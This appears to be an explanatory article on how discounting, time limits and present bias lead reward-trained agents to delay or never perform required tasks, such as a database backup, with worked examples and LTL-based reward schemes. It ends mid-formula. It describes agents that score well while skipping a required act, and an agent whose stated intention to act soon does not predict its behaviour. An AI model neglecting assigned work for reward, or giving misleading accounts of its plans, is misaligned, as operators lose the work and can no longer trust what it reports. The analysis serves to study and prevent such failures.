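# Discounting, Time Limits and Procrastination in Trained Agents

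## Requirements that something must eventually happen, and agents trained on reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Some things people want from an agent fit this scheme badly, such as a requirement that something eventually happen. Training usually gives later rewards less weight, or splits the agent's experience into episodes that end at a time limit. In either case, an agent can score well while it delays the required act or never performs it.

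Suppose an agent looks after a company's database, and the operator tells it to back the database up "at some point". Every minute, the agent either starts the backup or does something else. If the log shows no backup after a day, that doesn't prove disobedience, because the agent could still start in the next minute. This remains true however long the log grows. By contrast, a single line of the log can prove that the agent broke the instruction "never delete the customer table", and a log that runs to midnight on Friday shows whether it followed the instruction "back up by midnight on Friday".

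### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists met this difference in the 1970s, when they tried to prove programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, split the properties one might want to prove into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The names came from Petri nets, an older mathematical model of concurrent systems. Robert Floyd's existing method was used to prove that a program could not stop with a wrong answer and that it would stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he needed something more general, because few programs made of several interacting processes are supposed to stop.

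Both notions were informal at first. Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops counts as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set P of executions, the ones that comply. The definitions then run as follows:

- P is a safety requirement if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch u such that no continuation v brings uv back into P.
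- P is a liveness requirement if every finite opening stretch u has at least one continuation v such that uv lies in P.

For "never delete the customer table", u is the log up to and including the deletion. Any log can still satisfy "back up at some point", because it can be continued with a backup. Alpern and Schneider write that under a liveness requirement "no partial execution is irremediable".

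Under these definitions, the only requirement that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the empty one, which every execution meets. Many requirements combine the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the safety half of "keep the old backup until the new one is complete" forbids deleting the old copy too early, and the liveness half requires that the new copy eventually be finished. An agent that keeps the old copy forever and never starts the new one meets the safety half. Lamport makes the same point in the tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* about mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in a protected part of their code at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters that part trivially satisfies the rule.

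A log alone cannot prove disobedience, because the definitions cover every conceivable sequence of states, including those the agent could not produce. But a proof may be possible with knowledge of the agent or the world. Someone who also reads the agent's program may find that no path in it leads to the backup command, and can then prove that the backup will never happen. Likewise, someone who knows that a fire destroyed the database before it was backed up knows that the instruction has failed. Such knowledge may be hard to get when the agent is a large trained network.

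Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement formally makes it a safety requirement, even though it still calls for an act and most safety requirements forbid one. Lamport considers the complaint that liveness is useless because a program that eventually finishes might run for a billion years. He replies that finishing in less than a billion years is a safety property, because the first billion years of the execution, a finite stretch, are enough to determine whether it holds. The same is true of a requirement to make a backup within k steps. If the first k steps contain no backup, nothing that happens later can meet the deadline.

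A tester can check a deadline of 1,000 steps by running the agent for 1,000 steps. An execution meets a liveness requirement, which sets no deadline, exactly when it meets some deadline. That deadline could fall after any test ends, so no test, however long, can establish a failure. Lamport still thinks liveness requirements are worth having. He calls infinite executions a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of whole numbers, and points out that an algorithm that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either. In the same way, proving that an execution fails a liveness requirement proves that it misses every deadline.

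### Reward, discounting and the effective horizon

The standard model of reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024) covers in detail in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides time into steps. At step t, the agent observes the state sₜ of its environment and chooses an action aₜ using a rule called its policy, written π. It then receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process.

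What training tries to maximise is the expected value of the return, a weighted sum of the rewards from now on:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The return, Rₜ, is the sum of these discounted rewards, and most learning algorithms rely on its recursive form, Rₜ = rₜ + γRₜ₊₁. The value of a state s under a policy, V(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows that policy.

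According to Murphy, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and it also makes the agent favour rewards that arrive soon. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. So if the database agent earns 1 for finishing the backup and nothing for anything else, each minute of delay reduces the reward's value by about one per cent, and the best policy is to start at once. If the agent could use the same minutes to earn other rewards, postponing the backup can earn it the most.

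Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T therefore acts as though it had on the order of T steps left. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, or two seconds.

This lifetime is the effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, a formula that *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for tasks without a natural end. The horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. This is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps H after which the remaining share of the total weight is at most a chosen tolerance η.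 For the discounting described here, that share is γᴴ, so H is ln η / ln γ, rounded up.

| Discount factor γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps until 1% of the total weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The horizon in ordinary time depends on the length of a step. For the database agent, which decides once a minute, γ = 0.999 gives a rule-of-thumb horizon of just under 17 hours. Suppose the only reward for a backup comes 30 days from now, when a disk fails and the company needs the copy. That is 43,200 steps away, so the reward's weight is less than one part in a billion billion, and the agent would prefer almost any immediate reward, however small.

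Raising γ is the obvious remedy, but Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that as γ approaches 1, learning slows and most algorithms of this type become unstable. How high γ must be also depends on how the environment works, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

### How an episode ends, and what the agent assumes comes next

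Much of training takes place in episodes, in which the agent starts from an initial state, acts for a while, and then starts again. A game of chess ends on its own, but keeping a database safe has no natural end, so training has to cut it off at some point.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for training environments, distinguishes two reasons an episode can stop. Termination means the agent has reached a state where the task is over, through success or failure, so there is no further reward. Truncation means a time limit ran out although the task could have continued. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

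Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the last lap terminates the episode, the best driving may leave the car about to crash just past the finish line, since nothing after the line counts. If the end of the last lap is a truncation, training rewards driving as though the race continued. The agent then earns slightly less reward before the line but keeps the car under control.

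The distinction enters the arithmetic through bootstrapping, the practice of using the agent's own estimate of future reward in place of rewards it has not yet observed. An agent could instead wait for the end of each episode and add up what it received. Murphy describes that approach, Monte Carlo estimation, as often much less efficient. A bootstrapping agent updates after a single step. Having moved from state s to state s′ with reward r, it shifts its estimate V(s) a little towards the target

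r + γV(s′).

If s′ is terminal, the second term has to be zero, so training code uses a yes-or-no flag to mark final states. After a truncation the term should stay, because s′ still has value even though the later rewards were not recorded. If the code sets the flag at every time limit, the algorithm treats the value beyond the limit as zero, and repeated updates carry that error back to earlier states.

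The same distinction determines whether an "eventually" requirement has failed when a log ends without the required event. Alpern and Schneider treat a finished execution as repeating its last state forever, and Murphy models a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, with zero reward. So if an episode terminates without a backup, the requirement has failed because no backup can follow, but if a time limit truncates the episode, we don't know whether a backup would have followed.

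A time limit can also be part of the task itself, such as a deadline. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* points out that when all episodes share one fixed length, the best policy in general depends on the time step. The standard fix is to include the time in the state. The database agent should act differently with ten minutes left before midnight on Friday than with ten hours left, but it can do so only if its observations differ between the two situations.

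### Writing requirements down

English is loose about time, so researchers who train agents on such requirements usually write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. LTL starts from simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as p for "a backup finishes now", joins them with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and adds four operators:

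- Xp: p holds at the next step.
- Fp: p holds now or at some later step.
- Gp: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

F is easiest to read as "eventually" and G as "always", and combinations of them express most of the requirements that matter here.

| Formula | Read aloud | An instance for the database |
|---|---|---|
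| Fp | eventually p | At least one backup finishes. |
| GFp | always eventually p; infinitely often p | Backups keep finishing, without a last one. |
| FGp | eventually always p | From some moment on, an up-to-date copy exists at every step. |
| G(p → Fq) | whenever p, then eventually q | Every request for a backup leads to a backup, at once or later. |

The order of F and G matters. Under GFp, the gaps between one p and the next can be any length, as long as another p always comes. Under FGp, p can fail only finitely many times and must then hold at every step. The response requirement, G(p → Fq), corresponds to what Lamport calls "leads to". Its opening G makes it apply to every request; without it, the formula covers only a request made at the first step. All four are liveness requirements so long as p and q are things that can happen, since any log can be continued in a way that satisfies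 them. A prohibition such as G¬p is a safety requirement. So is a deadline, which LTL can spell out step by step. For example, "p or Xp or XXp" means that p holds within two steps.

Because chance plays a part in most environments, a policy usually meets a requirement only with some probability. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, therefore look for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy meets the formula. Training gives no direct signal of this probability. They note that, without further assumptions about the environment, a finite stretch of behaviour offers evidence that the formula holds but does not prove it. So the designer substitutes a reward that the agent can observe, and the algorithm maximises the discounted sum of that reward.

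Policies can then be ranked by expected return or by satisfaction probability, and the same policy may not come top in both rankings. The policy with the highest expected return delays if waiting earns a small reward at every step. If the agent could act at each step but keeps postponing, the behaviour is called procrastination, which here implies no feelings. The policy hurries if discounting makes a quick, risky route worth more than a slow, certain one. It stops short if the agent has learned in training that nothing after a certain step counts. An agent that cannot find the backup command leaves the same empty log as any of these, so discounting or a time limit cannot be identified as the cause from the log alone.

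## When postponement earns the most reward

The designer's choice of rewards can determine whether an agent does a chore at once, delays it or never does it. Suppose the database agent needs one step to make a backup, and the operator wants one backup at some point. Steps are numbered from 0. Assume also that the agent knows exactly how its environment works, so it has nothing to learn. If it delays, then delaying is the best policy for the given reward, and more training would not remove the delay.

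### A chore that costs something

Making the backup slows the database down for customers, so suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of −1 for making it and no reward for anything else. The return from step 0 for a backup at step t is then −γᵗ. With γ < 1, this return is higher the later the agent makes the backup, but never making it is best, with a return of 0. This is true even without discounting, because the reward gives the agent no reason to make the backup. With γ = 1, a backup has a return of −1 at any step, and never making it still has a return of 0.

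Now suppose an auditor charges the agent 2 at step 100 if there is still no backup. With γ = 0.99, the agent compares these returns:

- backup at once: −1
- backup at step 99: −0.99⁹⁹, or about −0.37
- no backup: −2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −0.73

The agent waits until step 99, which still meets the deadline. In this case, discounting does cause the delay, because without it the agent would be indifferent among all 100 steps.

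Waiting this long leaves little time to retry after a failure. If each attempt gives a reward of −1 and fails one time in ten, the best policy is to try at step 98 and, if that fails, again at step 99. This misses the deadline one time in a hundred. Starting at step 90 would allow ten attempts and cut the risk to one in ten billion, but the agent gains more discounted reward from delaying the −1 by eight steps than it would from the lower risk.

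An agent may never start a job that takes many steps. Suppose the backup takes L steps and the agent loses 1 unit of reward when it starts. At the last possible starting time, the penalty is L steps away and its discounted size is 2γᴸ, so the agent starts only if 2γᴸ is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99, that holds for L up to 68. If the job takes 69 steps or more, the agent never starts and misses a deadline it could have met. Starting earlier is even less attractive, because the agent would lose the 1 unit sooner, while the penalty would still come at the deadline.

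An agent will start a job of L steps only if the penalty exceeds γ⁻ᴸ, which is 2.7 for a job of 100 steps and about 23,000 for a job of 1,000 steps. The exact threshold depends on when the agent receives the negative reward for doing the job. If that negative reward is spread evenly over the job, a penalty of 2 is enough for jobs of up to 124 steps, provided the deadline leaves enough time to finish them.

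Economists have modeled the same pattern in people. In *Read This Paper Later*, Fischer (1999) models a student who must put a fixed number of hours into a term paper by a deadline and who discounts the future at a constant rate. The student works more as the deadline approaches. If every hour of leisure is worth the same to her, she does no work at first and then works around the clock. However, Fischer finds that serious delay requires an extremely high discount rate or an unusual tolerance for swings in leisure, and so doubts that constant discounting explains much human procrastination.

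That doubt is weaker for trained agents, which often discount the future far more steeply than people do. Even at γ = 0.999, the database agent's effective horizon is less than a day.

### Reward that stops when the chore is done

Suppose instead that the episode terminates when the backup finishes. Until then, the agent earns r per step for keeping the database responsive, and it earns R for finishing. Finishing at once is worth R. Never finishing is worth r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). The agent therefore never finishes if

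r > (1 − γ)R.

Comparing a finish now with a finish one step later gives the same condition. Because the agent faces the same choice at every step, it either finishes immediately or never finishes, unless the two options are exactly tied.

With r = 1 and R = 50, never finishing is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore does the chore at step 0 when γ = 0.9 and never does it when γ = 0.99. The change comes at γ = 0.98, where never finishing is worth 50, the same as finishing at step 0.

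In other reward schemes, raising γ reduces procrastination. Suppose the chore carries a penalty of 1, finishing it earns nothing, and the designer penalizes the agent 0.02 for every step without a backup. The total discounted penalty for never acting is then 0.02/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore never makes the backup, while the one with γ = 0.99 makes it at once. To predict whether an agent will procrastinate, we need to know both the discount factor and which rewards or penalties stop when the chore is done.

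The designer can repair the first scheme in two ways. One is to set the reward for finishing, R, above r/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The other is to keep the episode running and continue giving r after the backup. The agent then loses no reward by finishing, so any positive R is enough at any γ below 1.

If only a net reward for the backup itself is at stake, discounting makes the agent hurry, which can lower the satisfaction probability. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses a quick backup worth 1 now over a carefully checked one worth 2 after 69 steps.

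### Immortal agents are lazy

So far we have assumed that the chore is worth the same whenever the agent does it. If its value grows over time, even an agent that doesn't discount may wait forever. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter came across this problem while working on AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He had to decide how far ahead such an agent should look.

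*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the simplest example. An agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action. If it does so at step k, counting from 1, it receives a reward of (k − 1)/k once and nothing afterwards. An agent that lives for m steps should wait until step m to act. As m grows, the best time to act gets later, and an agent with an unlimited life never acts. It receives 0, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

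Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a second example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days earns the most reward by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. If it alternated between two days of work and four days off, only about 73 of its days would be holidays. An agent that lives for 10,100 days should work for the first 100. If its life has no end, the agent puts the holiday off indefinitely and again receives nothing. Despite the heading, this agent wouldn't look lazy to an observer, since it works every day.

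In the first example, discounting keeps the agent from postponing forever, although it caused postponement when the agent faced a chore that carried a penalty. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 multiplies the reward by k²/(k² − 1) and its weight by γ. This increases the discounted reward only while k² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so the agent acts at about step 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and at γ = 0.999 the best step is 32.

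Discounting can prevent endless postponement, but someone has to choose the discount factor, γ. Hutter points out that the effective horizon is arbitrary, and that "every damping introduces a time scale". Letting γ approach 1 brings the postponement problem back.

As an alternative, Hutter considers weights that fall as the agent ages, such as 1/k² at step k. The agent's effective horizon then grows in proportion to its age, which he compares to people aged k seldom planning more than about k years ahead. Such an agent is very short-sighted when young. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which behave much like 1/k², it would act at step 2 in the first example and receive only 1/2. Hutter leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a central problem for any AI system that plans or hardly matters as long as the horizon is large enough.

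### Fixed and moving horizons

An agent with a fixed horizon adds up all rewards until a set date. An agent with a moving horizon adds up the rewards of the next H steps, so the end of the window moves forward with each step. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent with a moving horizon postpones acting forever and so receives no reward. Acting at step t gives a reward of t/(t + 1), and the agent considers only the current step and the next. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, intending to act at step 2. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again, and the same happens at every later step. An agent with a fixed horizon that ends after step 2 would also wait at step 1, but it would then act at step 2 as planned.

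The difference between the two agents is time consistency. A time-consistent agent later carries out the plan it now prefers, unless something unexpected happens. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of reward weights at each step and ask which lists keep its plans stable in every environment. They prove that, for all rewards still to come, the weights at step k must be the weights at step 1 multiplied by some constant, so that their proportions stay the same. A fixed horizon meets this condition, but a moving horizon does not, because the reward just beyond the window has no weight now and full weight one step later.

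Often the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that discounting by a constant factor is then the only time-consistent method. If w(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away, a reward one step further off counts w(n + 1)/w(n) times as much. As time passes, both rewards come closer and n falls, so the agent's preference between them stays the same only if this ratio is the same for every n. If that constant ratio is γ, w(n) must be proportional to γⁿ.

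In Hutter's first example, the different ways of looking ahead lead to these results:

| How the agent weighs rewards | Step at which it acts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, until a fixed end at step 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Equally, without an end | never | 0 |
| Equally, over a moving window of two steps | never | 0 |
| By γ = 0.99 per step | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| By γ = 0.999 per step | 32 | 0.97 |
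| By 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k | 2 | 0.50 |

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, measured by its weights at step 1, is bounded by how much its weights change over time, plus an arbitrarily small term. Rounding errors and cutting off a discounted sum at a great enough depth therefore matter little. A two-step window is a much larger departure. They also observe that programs with a fixed search depth rarely have serious problems in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward delay as their example does.

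A time-consistent agent can still procrastinate. The agent that made its backup at step 99 had planned to do so since step 0, and the agent that never finished had never planned to finish. The agent with the moving horizon plans to act and then doesn't. If an operator could ask all three whether they intend to make the backup soon, only that one would say yes, and its answer wouldn't help the operator predict what it will do.

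### Hyperbolic discounting and the economics of procrastination

People often seem to change their minds in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce both choices, which no constant discount factor can do. It gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience. With κ = 1 per day, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 at first, so the person prefers the $110. Thirty days later they are worth 100 and 55, so the person prefers the $100.

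Mathematicians call the choice of when to do a one-time chore a stopping problem. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) notes that such problems are generally time-inconsistent when the discount factor isn't constant. The same holds for a simulated learning agent that discounts hyperbolically.

Economists often use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968. Immediate rewards and costs have a weight of 1, and those 1, 2, 3, … steps away have weights of βγ, βγ², βγ³, …. The factor β, between 0 and 1, applies equally to all later rewards and costs. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call such preferences present-biased. If β = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting.

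Suppose the cost of a chore grows by 10 per cent a day, and the agent halves all future costs (β = 1/2, γ = 1). The chore costs 1 today and will cost 1.10 tomorrow, but the agent counts tomorrow's cost as 0.55, so it puts the chore off. Tomorrow it will compare 1.10 with half of 1.21 and put the chore off again, and the same will happen every day after that. After 30 days the chore costs 17 times as much, and the agent still intends to do it the next day. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99 and no present bias would have done it on the first day.

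Akerlof pointed out in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) that such losses build up, with a long series of decisions that each lose a little adding up to a large loss. In his best-known example, someone keeps putting off mailing a package. In 2014, Kleinberg and Oren turned this kind of story into a general model that represents a task as a network of states. Each link has a cost, and the agent has to get from the start to the goal. At each state, the agent exaggerates the cost of the next link relative to later ones, takes one step along the path that seems to have the lowest total cost, and then plans again.

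*Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) describes a network in which, from every state, the agent can either finish at a cost of c or move, at a small cost x, to another state from which finishing again costs c. The agent moves on whenever x + βc is less than c. With c = 1, x = 0.1 and β = 1/2, it always moves on, because 0.6 is less than 1. If the network is long enough, the total cost can exceed the minimum by any factor. Kleinberg and Oren proved that any network in which a present-biased agent incurs far more than the minimum cost must contain a large copy of this structure.

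In this network, an agent with a constant discount factor puts the chore off if x is less than (1 − γ)c. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is 0.01, so at x = 0.1 the agent finishes the chore at once. When it does postpone, the delay is worthwhile by its own fixed weights, whereas the present-biased agent ends up with a result it would have rejected at the start.

An agent whose bias varies from day to day behaves quite differently. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) describes a student who, each day, has a 2/3 chance of seeing that day's effort as three times its real size and a 1/3 chance of seeing it correctly. If the effort required grows by 10 per cent a day, this student acts on any given day with probability 1/3. The chance that the chore is undone after 30 days is about 5 in a million, and the expected effort is only 1.25 times the effort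 required on the first day.

With a fixed chance of acting each day, the student meets the requirement "eventually do the chore" with probability 1, but the cost may still be high. In Gravin and colleagues' example, the cost of the homework doubles every day, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of days until the deadline.

### What a deadline or self-knowledge changes

A deadline that forces a present-biased agent to act on the last day prevents endless delay. But the agent may still wait until that day, when the chore is most burdensome. The agent does better if it can predict its own behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare a naive agent, which believes it will follow its present plan, with a sophisticated one, which knows that its later preferences will differ.

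In the first example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. In the second, the same person has a free ticket to one of the same four films. Agents with a present bias halve the value of anything in the future.

| Agent | Writes the report | Uses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | week 1 | week 4 |
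| Present bias, naive | week 4 | week 3 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | week 2 | week 1 |

The naive agent puts off the report because missing a film worth 5 next week counts as a loss of only 2.5, less than the 3 it would lose by missing this week's film. It makes the same mistake in weeks 2 and 3, and misses the best film, worth 13, in week 4. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. In week 3 it would wait, because half of 13 is less than 8. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean writing the report in week 4, and half of 13 is more than 5, so it would write the report in week 2. It knows this in week 1, so it can wait until the next week.

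In the ticket example, self-knowledge leads to a worse outcome. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would settle for the third film rather than wait for the fourth. It would therefore take the second film, and because it foresees this too, it takes the first.

In the growing-cost example, self-knowledge helps a lot. Suppose the agent has to do the chore by day 30. The naive agent does it on day 30, at nearly 16 times the day-1 cost. A sophisticated agent will accept a delay of up to seven days, because half of 1.1⁷ is less than 1, but it won't accept eight. On day 22 it would therefore act rather than wait until day 30. Working backwards, it would act on day 14 rather than wait until day 22, and on day 6 rather than wait until day 14. So it does the chore on day 6, at 1.6 times the day-1 cost. Fischer makes the general point that present bias alone doesn't produce endless delay in Akerlof's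 model, because the agent must also be wrong about what it will do later.

Lattimore and Hutter apply the same idea to the agent with a two-step window. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy that no player would want to abandon when its turn comes. Such a policy always exists in their setting. Their example has two, one that acts at every odd step and one that acts at every even step. The player at step 1 prefers the even-step policy, so the agent receives 2/3 instead of nothing. But this solution assumes that the agent knows exactly how its weights will change and that all the players settle on the same policy. Because of such difficulties, they recommend using time-consistent weights instead.

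A sophisticated agent can also restrict its own later choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* calls an agent pre-committed if it makes a plan once and forces its future selves to follow it.

For naive agents, someone else has to change the task. Halpern and Saraf (2023) explain in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* that Kleinberg and Oren represent a deadline by deleting links from the network, which removes some ways of postponing. Halpern and Saraf study how to break a job into smaller parts. If an agent sees immediate effort as twice its real size, and the job lies on the path that takes the least total effort, the best division into two parts puts a third of the work first. The agent then overestimates the effort of the job by only a third. As the number of parts grows, this overestimate shrinks towards zero.

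Predicting its own choices or committing to a plan doesn't increase the value an agent gets if it discounts by a constant factor. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for time-consistent discount weights, an agent gets the same value whether it follows the best plan from the start, replans at every step or treats its future selves as other players in a game. With γ = 0.99, the agent that earns 1 per step until it finishes a backup worth 50 already predicts correctly that it will never finish. To get the backup made, the designer has to change the rewards, the discount factor or the choices open to the agent.

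## Discounted reward and the probability that the requirement is met

In the examples so far, the designer set the rewards by hand. Researchers who start from an LTL formula usually derive the reward from it, so that the agent earns reward only for meeting the requirement. Waiting then earns nothing, but discounting can still lead the agent to a policy that is less likely to meet the requirement than another available policy.

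### From a formula to a reward

A program first translates the formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and changes state at each step depending on which of the formula's basic facts are true. Certain states count as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for three of the database requirements:

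- Fp, at least one backup finishes: the automaton starts in "not yet" and moves to "done", the accepting state, when a backup finishes. It then stays there.
- GFp, backups keep finishing: the automaton is in its accepting state after every step in which a backup finishes, and in the other state after every step in which none does.
- G(p → Fq), every request leads to a backup: a request moves the automaton from "nothing outstanding", the accepting state, to "outstanding", and the next backup moves it back.

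The fourth requirement, FGp, is harder because no record of the past shows whether an up-to-date copy will exist at every step from now on. The agent therefore gets an extra action to declare that p will always hold from this point. The automaton then enters an accepting state and stays there as long as p holds, but the first failure moves it to a non-accepting state it can't leave. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare the declaration to a guess. The agent can't take it back within an episode but can guess differently in the next one.

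The designer then runs the automaton alongside the environment, and the agent chooses its actions based on the states of both. The automaton's state serves as memory. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, give an example in which this memory is insufficient. An agent stands between two places and must visit each of them infinitely often. If it observes the same thing every time it returns to the middle, then under a deterministic policy it always turns the same way and never visits the other place. They add a record of the places still to visit in the current round.

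Finally, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when the automaton is in an accepting state, and 0 at other steps. The designer doesn't need to know how the environment works. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) presented the first solution for agents that learn to meet such requirements without building a model of the environment. It used this type of automaton in place of the Rabin automata of earlier proposals. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the best policy under the earlier rewards could fail to meet a requirement that another policy was certain to meet.

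The automaton can be large. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' tasks, a robot keeps checking on a baby, returns to its charger each time, and tells an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton has 47 states and the robot's world has 20 squares, which gives 940 combined states.

### Haste

Suppose the agent must eventually carry a backup tape to a vault. The safe route takes 50 steps and always succeeds. A short cut takes 5 steps and succeeds 70 per cent of the time; otherwise the agent loses the tape for good. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival, the safe route is worth γ⁵⁰ and the short cut 0.7γ⁵.

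| Discount factor γ | Safe route | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.697 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent takes the short cut, which meets the requirement with probability 0.7, although the safe route would meet it with certainty. At γ = 0.999 it takes the safe route. If the automaton's "done" state keeps giving a reward of 1 per step after arrival, this multiplies both returns by 1/(1 − γ), so the agent's choice at each γ stays the same.

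The agent takes the short cut only if its chance of success is above γ⁴⁵. If the short cut succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the choice changes at γ = 0.992, an effective horizon of about 127 steps. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the horizon would have to be about 4,500 steps, but choosing wrongly matters less in that case. At γ = 0.999, the agent gives up at most 4.4 percentage points of satisfaction probability by taking the short cut.

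### When a higher discount factor does not help

The tape has to arrive only once. For a requirement such as GFp, raising γ can make matters worse. Voloshin and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first leads with certainty to a cycle that passes through an accepting state every second step. The second is a gamble. With probability α it leads to an accepting state that the agent never leaves, so a reward arrives at every step, and otherwise it leads to a dead end. Counted from the first reward, the returns are:

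- certain action: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- gamble: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the gamble has the higher return when

α > 1/(1 + γ).

This threshold is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at γ = 0.99. It falls towards one half as γ approaches 1, because a far-sighted agent in effect compares the average reward per step, which is 1/2 for the certain action and α for the gamble. If the certain action brought a backup only every tenth step, the threshold would fall towards one tenth, and at γ = 0.99 the agent would accept a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of success.

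For α between 1/2 and 1, the agent gambles only if γ exceeds 1/α − 1, so Voloshin and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that it gambles "for any γ". With α = 0.6, an agent with γ below 2/3 takes the certain action. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) reworks the example with α = 0.99 and gives the right range, γ above about 0.01. The correction helps little in practice, because no single discount factor is right for both this task and the one with the tape. An agent with γ below 2/3 would take the short cut with the tape, where the right choice needs γ above 0.992.

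### Discounting only when a reward arrives

Voloshin and colleagues' remedy, eventual discounting, applies γ only at steps where the automaton is in an accepting state. So the first reward has weight 1, the second γ, and the third γ², however long the agent takes between them. A run with n accepting visits has a return of (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and a run with infinitely many has a return of 1/(1 − γ).

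In the gambling example, the certain action is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and the gamble α/(1 − γ), so the agent takes the certain action whenever α is below 1. It also takes the safe route with the tape, at any γ between 0 and 1.

Some error remains, because a run can collect rewards for a while and then fail. Multiply every return by 1 − γ, so that a run that satisfies the formula counts as 1. A failing run ought to count as 0, but with n accepting visits it counts as 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n·log(1/γ). From this Voloshin and colleagues derive a bound on how far the agent's policy can fall short of the highest possible satisfaction probability:

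shortfall ≤ 2·log(1/γ)·sup O

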